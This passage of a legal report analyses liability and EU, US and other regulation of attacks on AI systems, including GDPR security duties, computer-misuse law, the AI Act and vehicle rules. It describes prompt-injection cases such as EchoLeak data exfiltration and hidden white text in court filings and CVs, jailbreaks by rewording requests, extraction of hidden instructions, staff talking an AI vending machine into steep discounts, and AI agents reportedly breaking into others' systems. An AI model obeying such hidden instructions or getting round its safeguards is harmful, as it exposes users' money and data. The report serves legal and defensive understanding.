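| A leaked medical history | No |

If the theft made the customer ill, medically recognised psychological harm would be covered, including earnings lost because of the illness. The €8,000 would still not be covered, because the customer lost that money before becoming ill.

The customer can try to recover the loss through contract law, negligence or the rules on unauthorised payments. Each has problems, since the assistant's terms may limit liability and the customer gave the assistant permission to pay. Banks are already trying to avoid these losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details must bear any losses. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the bank also blocks outside agents from customer accounts.

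The argument for provider responsibility makes this gap hard to defend. The theft was foreseeable, the provider could reduce the risk, the customer couldn't inspect the model, and the thief has disappeared. Financial loss is usually excluded because it can spread without limit, for instance to every company delayed by one traffic accident, but that reason doesn't apply to a single customer who lost €8,000. The gap leaves providers of office assistants with little to fear from product liability, even though theft is the most likely aim of attacks on such assistants.

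In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act gives an injured person no right to damages, so the centre-right's argument doesn't address compensation. Even the withdrawn proposal would have left the question of whether financial loss counted to national law.

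### Duties to keep data secure

Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations that handle personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and to test those measures regularly. The duty applies to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and to any processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that runs an email assistant as a cloud service is usually at least a processor. A company that only sells software for customers to run on their own servers has no duty under Article 32.

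In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had published data from Bulgaria's tax agency on more than six million people. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its security was adequate. To avoid paying compensation, the organisation must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, and the fact that a criminal caused the leak is not enough. A well-founded fear that somebody will misuse the data can count as damage.

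The burden of proof is easier on victims under the GDPR than under the new product liability rules. If the email had made the assistant reveal the customer's bank login and a thief had then emptied the account, the customer might recover the money as damage from a breach of Article 32. The claim would be weaker if the assistant made the transfer itself, because the harm would not come from a leak. A company that lost only trade secrets in an attack like EchoLeak would have no claim, because the GDPR protects only personal data. Authorities can also fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 32.

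The United States has no general equivalent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham three times and obtained payment data on more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that the company had stored card details in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords, among other failings. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business itself is a victim of the crime.

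In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a company may be liable for foreseeable harm even if somebody else's act was the more immediate cause. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. This test closely resembles the argument from foreseeability, cost and inspection. Wyndham warned that the FTC could then sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket should not be immune from liability if 619,000 customers had fallen on its peels.

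The FTC could apply the same test to a provider that leaves an assistant open to a well-known prompt injection. But in *Wyndham* the court decided only that the agency had the power to sue, and the parties settled a few months later. The company's alleged failings were elementary, and a case against a provider that had installed good filters would be much harder to win. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a "reasonable" security programme because it was too vague to enforce. The FTC could face the same problem with prompt injection, because nobody has yet defined precisely what reasonable protection against it includes. Victims can't sue under this statute themselves.

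### The rulings so far

As of December 2026, no known court ruling or enforcement action makes a provider liable because an outsider manipulated its AI system. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by AI agents, according to Stanciuc, but those cases concern what the agents did to others. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators wants civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models that are misused.

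The courts have punished attackers instead. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut court, hid white text in his filings telling any AI model to agree with him and work towards reversing a decision by the clerk. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that the judge noticed odd white space while reading the documents on paper. After a formal warning, Elliott hid more text, including a message saying he hoped the reader couldn't see it. On 6 August 2026 the judge withdrew his right to file electronically but let the case continue on paper.

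The court does not use AI, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), so the text had no effect on its decisions. The judge didn't need to find an effect, because he relied on the court's power over its own proceedings and on the duty to file documents in good faith. He also cited the case of a Brazilian labour court that had fined lawyers for hidden instructions. The fine was 84,000 reais, according to Sofia's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (2026).

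Brazil's Supreme Court has since also had to deal with prompt injection. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that two justices voted in September to fine a lawyer who had admitted using it and blamed "anguish". *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer 5,000 reais for prompt injection a few days later.

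These cases are easier to resolve than most attacks because the attackers had signed their documents, and courts have always been able to punish people who deceive them. They therefore give little guidance on an attack sent by anonymous email, or on what the maker of a court's summarising tool would owe a party that lost because of a hidden instruction.

### Whether tricking a model is hacking

None of the sources on the Connecticut case describes any reliance on computer-misuse law. The main US statute in that area is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. It also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending a program, information or a command. "Damage" includes harm to the integrity of a system or its data.

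Calo, Evtimov and colleagues asked in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018) whether these rules fit attacks that mislead a model without breaking into anything. They found the answer unclear. If tricking a model does not count as hacking, the law may not cover some serious attacks and may give companies too little reason to defend against them. If it does count, the law may deter the researchers who find the weaknesses, and it could also apply to people who are plainly not hackers, such as a protester who wears patterned make-up to confuse a face-recognition camera.

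In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues examined specific attacks and found that American courts disagreed about what counts as authorised access. For example, copying a model through its public interface might be lawful in one part of the country and not in another. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading, and argued that this would improve security in the long run.

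The court did so a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in return for money. Although his reason was improper, the court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether only a technical barrier can close it or whether a contract can too.

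An outsider whose email makes an assistant send back private files has obtained information without permission, even though the assistant was allowed to read the files. A virus that runs under its victim's account does much the same. A jailbreaker, by contrast, has an account and is allowed to type whatever they like. After *Van Buren*, breaking the provider's terms of use is probably not enough to make jailbreaking a crime, unless a court treats a model's trained refusals as a barrier to access. Refusals would be an unusual barrier, since the same request may succeed on the second attempt.

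Hidden text in a CV is harder to fit into the statute because the employer invited the file and the applicant obtains no information. A prosecutor could argue that the text damages the integrity of the ranking, but so does an applicant who exaggerates their skills in visible text. Fraud law seems to fit better because it concerns the deception rather than the software. Similarly, a sticker on a stop sign is not obviously a "transmission" to the car's computer, but laws against endangering traffic cover the vandal. The gap in the law for serious attackers is therefore smaller than it first appears. Researchers, who commit no fraud and endanger nobody, have more to lose from a broad reading of computer-misuse law.

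Companies have also tried to use the statute against each other. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025. In its complaint, it alleged that Pathway had logged in with someone else's professional details and typed prompts designed to extract the tool's hidden instructions. The alleged false login would make unauthorised access easier to prove than if Pathway had only typed the prompts.

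### Testers who mean well

At his hearing, Elliott claimed to have been a "dutiful citizen" checking the court's AI, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). The judge did not believe him. Elliott had told nobody about the supposed audit, stood to gain if the injections worked, and carried on after the warning. Aim Security's researchers, by contrast, reported EchoLeak privately and waited for the fix. The technique is similar in the two cases, so a law based only on technique would treat testers and attackers the same way.

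Permission is a researcher's surest protection, because most computer-misuse offences require unauthorised access. Many companies publish terms under which outsiders may test their products, and some pay them for what they find. But a company can authorise tests only of its own systems, so permission from an AI laboratory does not cover an attack on a bank that uses the laboratory's model. Losing an account can also end a project as effectively as a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that providers should promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts.

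Legal protection for researchers who test a system without permission varies by country. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers testing that is meant to find or fix a security flaw and is designed to avoid harm. It doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it leaves some doubt about research into problems that may not be security flaws, such as a chatbot that produces racist answers when users phrase a question in a certain way. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting this wider kind of AI research from the rules on bypassing digital locks.

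Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt researchers who meet several conditions, including prompt reporting and avoiding damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 had no such defence at the time, but the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that month that the government was looking at adding one.

The new product liability rules give providers mixed motives about outside testing. Once a researcher publishes an attack, a manufacturer can no longer argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness, and it may be liable if it fails to send out an update. A provider that cares mainly about lawsuits might therefore prefer that nobody test its system. But discouraging testers at home does not help it much if a laboratory abroad publishes the same attack, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the weakness, regardless of what the provider knew.

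## What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act is the EU's general rule on faults and attacks in high-risk AI systems such as the CV-ranking program. It has five short paragraphs in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main duties for such systems, into 87 requirements. Four people with a background in AI engineering and research sorted these requirements and found that only a minority deal directly with the ways AI can go wrong. Most call for a procedure or a document.

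The researchers started from 111 candidate requirements, only three of which came from the paragraph on attacks. That count is a poor measure of the work involved, because one requirement is simply to print the provider's contact details in the instructions, while a single sentence in Article 15 covers poisoned data, adversarial examples and attempts to extract secrets.

### Accuracy that lasts

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure for any of them. The provider chooses how to measure accuracy and must declare the result in the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's annex on technical documentation to mean that the provider should measure accuracy both overall for the intended purpose and for specific groups of people.

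The choice of metric can make a poor system look good. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants deserve an interview. A program that rejects everyone is right 95% of the time. If applicants switch to an unfamiliar layout, it still scores 95%, so it looks perfectly robust. But the share of deserving applicants it finds is zero with either layout. Nolte and colleagues want standards and official guidelines to include advice for providers on how to choose a suitable metric.

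For some systems, no metric works well. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that distributes scarce housing assistance. It has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so nobody can mark its decisions as simply right or wrong.

Performance must also stay consistent over the system's "lifecycle", which the Act doesn't define. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance, meaning scores that stay close to their average over time, could indicate consistency. This would identify erratic systems, but variance doesn't measure the direction of change or the level of performance. A program whose accuracy falls from 97% to 93%, 89% and 85% over four quarters has the same variance as one that rises through the same scores, and a program that stays at 60% has zero variance. A minimum score, checked at regular intervals, would protect applicants better.

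Consistent cybersecurity is harder to achieve than consistent accuracy. A ranking program left unchanged after its sale becomes less secure as applicants learn new ways to hide text, so the provider has to keep updating it to maintain the same level of security.

### Stricter words for faults

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty on faults is stricter. They treat "appropriate" in paragraph 1 as the general principle, and "as resilient as possible" as what that principle means for faults. Paragraph 4 also calls for organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones.

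The wording supports them, but the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, narrows the difference. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, without distinguishing between faults and attacks. A provider that could easily have blocked a well-known trick would struggle to argue that Article 15 requires less. Paragraph 5 is also more specific than paragraph 4, as it calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control a list of attacks, while paragraph 4 only suggests back-up and fail-safe plans.

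The wording matters most when the two goals conflict, since hardening a model against attack usually reduces its accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. Article 9 provides for "an appropriate balance" among the requirements, which allows hardening where attacks are likely. If the duty on faults always took priority, a provider could hardly ever harden a diagnostic model.

### Two definitions of cybersecurity

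Before the AI Act, the EU had already defined cybersecurity in the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a system of security certificates. That definition covers any circumstance, event or action that could harm computer systems or the people who depend on them. It therefore includes a flood in a server room, which Nolte and colleagues interpret the AI Act as treating as a matter of robustness because nobody intended it.

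Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict here because the certificate uses the broader definition.

The practical damage looks limited, because the presumption extends only as far as the certificate covers what Article 15 requires. A certificate that also deals with floods therefore does no harm. The certificate does not prove robustness either, since Article 42 mentions only cybersecurity. A more serious risk is a certificate that covers servers, passwords and encryption thoroughly but leaves out inputs designed to fool the model.

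### Components, systems and "model flaws"

Article 15 regulates whole systems, while most research on robustness concerns models. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component separately, including each model, and then combine the results. They rely on Article 15(5), which refers separately to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model.

Assessing each component separately helps an engineer find the part that needs repair, but it can't replace a test of the whole system. In EchoLeak, a Teams service that would fetch any web address was fairly harmless until a language model could put a secret into the address. Paragraph 5 also requires measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate", and a separate pass mark for every component would stop providers from using other parts of the system to protect a weak model.

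Paragraph 5 has a special rule for "AI specific vulnerabilities". Nolte and colleagues propose classing a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with rules written by a person.

This gives an odd result for CVs that contain hidden white text. If a simple keyword counter replaced the scoring model, a hidden command to praise the applicant would have no effect, so that weakness is AI-specific. A hidden list of skills would still raise the score, so that weakness is not AI-specific, even though the same filter stops both. The distinction matters little, because the first sentence of paragraph 5 requires resilience against people who exploit any vulnerability in the system.

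The list of attacks ends with "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. It could refer to programming errors, although the other attacks on the list work on models that have none. Nolte and colleagues read it as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This definition is nearly circular, because a vulnerability is already a weakness that someone can exploit.

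The term may be most useful as a catch-all. For instance, the list doesn't name prompt injection. A hidden command probably counts as an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but a provider might object that a model that follows instructions is doing what its developers trained it to do. Even so, a model that can't tell its user's instructions from a stranger's has a flaw in the ordinary sense of the word.

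### Whether a jailbreaker is an "unauthorised third party"

Paragraph 5 protects systems against "unauthorised third parties". A jailbreaker usually has a valid account, so on a literal reading the provider has authorised them and the paragraph doesn't apply.

It makes more sense to judge whether a third party is unauthorised by what they had permission to do than to read the term literally. An employer lets job applicants submit CVs, but it doesn't let them change their own scores by exploiting the software. On this reading, a member of the public who jailbreaks a high-risk system is an unauthorised third party. The literal reading would also exclude the job applicant, because the employer invited the CV. It would exclude most adversarial examples too, because attackers tend to submit them through the same channel as everyone else, and the list of attacks would then serve much less purpose.

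Even this reading leaves difficult cases. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Employees persuaded it to give steep discounts. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a later version in its offices, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A vending machine isn't a high-risk system, but the same thing could happen to one. Customers are free to ask for a discount, and a shopkeeper who agrees to a bad one has not suffered a cyberattack. It would be easier to call this an attack if a customer had posed as the machine's manager.

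The words "third party" presumably exclude the provider and the deployer. An employer that tricks its own ranking program into rejecting older applicants is therefore outside paragraph 5, and a recruiter on its staff probably is too. These cases come under Article 9, which requires the provider to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition of that term, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. A provider should therefore also expect automated agents that try thousands of inputs.

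Article 9 is less clear about what the provider must do after evaluating misuse. One provision requires measures only against risks that arise when people use the system as intended. Another requires the provider to reduce every risk it has identified and evaluated, which would include the risks of misuse. The second provision fits the article's purpose better, because there would be little reason to evaluate a risk that the provider could then ignore.

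### How much resilience is enough

Under Article 8, the required level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", as quoted by the Swiss legal site cdbf.ch. "Acknowledged" presumably excludes a method that one laboratory has only just published. But hireEZ already runs detectors for hidden text in its products, so a competitor would find it hard to justify having none in 2028. Product liability law is stricter because a manufacturer can't rely on what most of its industry knew, so a provider could comply with the AI Act and still owe compensation.

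Article 9 allows some risk to remain. The provider must first try to remove a risk through design, then control what it can't remove, and finally inform the deployer and perhaps train its staff. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article doesn't specify who decides whether it is. In practice the provider decides before sale, and an authority may disagree later.

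*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links this test to ALARP, a principle from British safety law that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts let a company omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a filter costs €200,000 a year and prevents harm worth €150,000, Learned Hand's formula doesn't require it, but ALARP probably would, because the cost isn't grossly disproportionate.

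Article 9 is unclear about whether cost matters. The phrase "as far as technically feasible" does not mention cost and sounds even stricter than ALARP. But the article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design, development or technical information, and cost presumably affects what is reasonable. Gardhouse and colleagues think this limit leaves out too much, because some harms emerge only when systems interact. They mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded at drivers' expense, which a test of one station's software would hardly reveal.

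The provider must also test the system before sale against "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. For example, it might decide that hidden text should lift no more than 1% of manipulated CVs into the top twenty. If it tests 300 randomly chosen manipulated CVs and none reaches the top twenty, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This result applies only to the kinds of manipulation included in the test.

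### The largest general-purpose models

A chatbot or an email assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it. The Act instead regulates some of the models behind such products. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. They must also mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

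Nolte and colleagues discuss whether "adequate" means less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. A court is unlikely to give much weight to the difference in the English wording, although an English dictionary suggests that "adequate" might mean less. The German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both, and all of the EU's language versions have equal legal force.

They also point out that Article 55 contains no duty on faults, so a developer doesn't have to show that its model copes with noisy or unfamiliar data. The duty to mitigate systemic risks may cover some unreliable behaviour, but only if it threatens large-scale harm.

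A recital on Article 55 lists the threats that cybersecurity should address, including model theft, the circumvention of safety measures and "accidental model leakage". The Act thus treats an accident as a cybersecurity problem, which doesn't fit the division between unintended faults and intended attacks that Nolte and colleagues find in Article 15. The list also makes it fairly clear that jailbreaks are a cybersecurity matter for models covered by Article 55, whoever carries them out.

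A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting Article 55. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the developer tests the model, develops scenarios in which it could cause harm and estimates that harm. The tests must show how the model behaves when it uses tools and carries out long tasks, and outside evaluators have a key role. The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

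Gardhouse and colleagues think the code suits agents better than Article 15 does, though they doubt anyone could have predicted all the tricks that customers tried on the vending machine. The code also gives developers less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only a standard creates a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

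The assistant that pays a thief is probably not a high-risk system, and the loss of €8,000 is not a systemic risk. The AI Act therefore seems not to require the assistant's provider to protect it against prompt injection, although few products are more exposed to such attacks.

### The amendments of July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which appears to be a mistake. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

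The regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. It also clarifies that an AI component that serves only convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people. For example, software that saves energy in a lift isn't a safety component if passengers stay safe when it breaks down.

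Systems already on the market don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A single sale is enough to qualify for this exemption, so a company that sells one copy of its ranking program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 15. If it later redesigns the program to resist a new attack, it may lose the exemption and have to comply with every requirement, which gives it a reason not to improve the product. A small security patch is presumably not a significant change, but the regulation doesn't set a threshold. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

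If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the regulation also requires the original provider to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand, possibly with a single sentence in its terms, that nobody may put the system to high-risk use.

The Cyber Resilience Act already let providers use compliance with it to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, and the European Union copied this route into the AI Act to make it more visible. The route reduces paperwork, but providers must still do the engineering work to address adversarial attacks. The manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must show that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Under a recital of the AI Act, the risk assessment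 should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

Many providers can't use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products and the cloud services they depend on, but generally not software that customers use only through a website. It also excludes medical devices and cars. A ranking program that employers install on their own computers would qualify, but one that runs entirely in a browser probably would not.

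Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, which has joined cars and aircraft on a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 15 and the rules on risk management, monitoring and incident reports, so the maker of a factory robot should end up with roughly the same duties in a single rulebook.

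The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. This rule doesn't contain the word "unauthorised", so a manufacturer would have less room to argue that it doesn't cover an attacker with a valid login.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material, but a provider can break it without having that purpose.

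A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system designed to make this material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a general system, users can obtain it without significant technical changes, and the safeguards are not reasonable and adequate. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

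The binding article covers misuse but doesn't mention circumvention. Recital 12 adds that safeguards must account for "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" that needs no significant technical modification. Weak protection against jailbreaks can therefore be part of the offence, whether or not the jailbreaker counts as an unauthorised third party.

Suppose an image editor refuses a direct request for an intimate picture of a real person but complies when the user rewords it. If the new wording works repeatedly and people share it online, the provider can't simply blame the users. If somebody retrains an openly available model on thousands of images to produce such pictures, that is probably a significant technical modification, and the original provider would not be responsible for it.

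The required strength of the safeguards is uncertain. Recital 12 mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and watching for abuse. Under the recital, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself uses the words "reliably prevent". If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, a million attempts produce 500 images. A provider might call that a sufficient reduction, but the people depicted would probably not consider it reliable prevention.

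Testing these safeguards is also legally risky, because a tester who gets past them may have produced illegal material. Recital 13 allows for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) under the ban on child abuse material. But that allowance depends on a defence in national law, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be unlawful in another.

### Monitoring and incident reports

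Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must monitor their products after sale according to a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. For example, the provider of a program that ranks CVs might track the share in which it detects hidden text. If that share suddenly fell from 1% to almost zero, applicants might have stopped hiding text, or they might have found a way to hide it that the detector misses. The provider would have to inspect a sample of CVs by hand to find out which.

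Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents to national authorities within two to fifteen days, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The limit is usually fifteen days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten if somebody has died and two if the incident is widespread or has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. Providers of stand-alone systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

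The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form with its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) explains that the draft guidance also deals with overlaps between reporting duties. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it usually reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act.

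It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet. They formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, because they are outside the chapter that the 2026 regulation postponed. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines this category doesn't apply until December 2027, so the most natural reading is that they have no practical effect before then.

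Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines. The duty also covers products that were on the market before it began.

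This duty can arise even if nobody has been harmed, whereas the duty in Article 73 arises only after a serious incident. EchoLeak would have triggered neither duty, because researchers reported it before any known attack on a customer. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include prompt injection. A new filter would presumably count as a mitigating measure, even if it stopped only some attacks.

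| Duty | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, largest general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applies, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerability and incident reports | 11 September 2026 | Applies |
| Ban on sexual deepfake and child-abuse systems | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Articles 72 and 73, monitoring and incident reports | 2 August 2026 | Probably no practical effect yet |
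| Article 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Not yet |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main security requirements | 11 December 2027 | Not yet |
| Article 15, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet |
| Equivalent rules for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

### Fines

The AI Act's highest fines are for breaking its bans. They can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Article 15 or Article 55 the maximum is €15 million or 3%, and for giving authorities misleading information it is €7.5 million or 1%. A manufacturer that fails to file the reports the Cyber Resilience Act requires can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5%.

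For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 regulation extended this rule to slightly larger companies, called small mid-caps, except for breaches of the bans. A company with 400 employees and an annual turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million if its recruitment software fails to meet Article 15. If its image editor's safeguards are so weak that it breaks the new ban, the company risks a fine of up to €35 million, more than a third of its turnover.

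The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can fine these providers for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. If a provider ignores the Office's orders, the Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. A company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion could have to pay about €1.4 million for each day of delay.

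## What other countries and sector regulators require

A carmaker needs a cybersecurity approval to sell a model in Germany but not to sell the same model in Texas. American car regulators mostly wait until a defect appears and then require a recall, while European ones want evidence before the first sale. Rules for other products and in other countries are closer to one of these approaches or combine them. Many of the most detailed documents about attacks on AI are only advice.

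### Recalls of American cars

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards before selling them. Under the Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. Fines for a related series of violations can exceed $100 million.

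NHTSA applies these powers to software too. It regards automated driving technology as motor vehicle equipment, according to King & Spalding's *NHTSA Releases Guidance on Enforcement of Safety-Related Defects in Automated Vehicle Technologies*, so a company that supplies only the software can have recall duties. In a 2016 bulletin quoted by the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2016), the agency considered software defective once engineers know the root cause of a hazard, even if nothing has failed yet. This helps with faults in rare conditions, because NHTSA doesn't have to wait for a crash. Waymo recalled its cars over construction zones without having reported a collision in one.

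The agency's position on attacks is less settled. In April 2016 it proposed to treat a vulnerability as a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk (NHTSA, 2016). ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies* seems to describe this proposal. NHTSA would have considered the expertise and equipment an attacker needs, and it regarded hacking attempts as foreseeable even before anyone had made one. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Addresses Hacking and Cybersecurity* notes that confirmed attacks would have strengthened the case for finding a defect. After receiving comments, the agency removed cybersecurity from the final bulletin and left it to later guidance, but added that manufacturers must still follow the Safety Act, including on cybersecurity.

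An earlier recall had already shown that the Act can apply to a security flaw. In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, although it knew of no attack on a customer.

A car's weakness to doctored stop signs is harder to classify as a defect than the Jeep flaw. The attacker needs only a printer and some tape, which favours calling the weakness a defect. But somebody has to go to each junction, whereas the Jeep flaw exposed every affected car at once. A recall also requires a remedy, and no update can prevent every sticker from fooling a camera.

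NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers to consider attacks on sensors, including altered road signs. Popular Science's *US government updates cybersecurity recommendations for vehicles* notes that the agency regards sensor tampering as an emerging concern. The recommendations are voluntary, but a manufacturer would still have to recall its cars if a vulnerability to such attacks turned out to be a safety defect.

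### Approval of cars under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 binds vehicle manufacturers in the countries that apply it, which include EU members, Japan and Britain but not the United States. It has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne.

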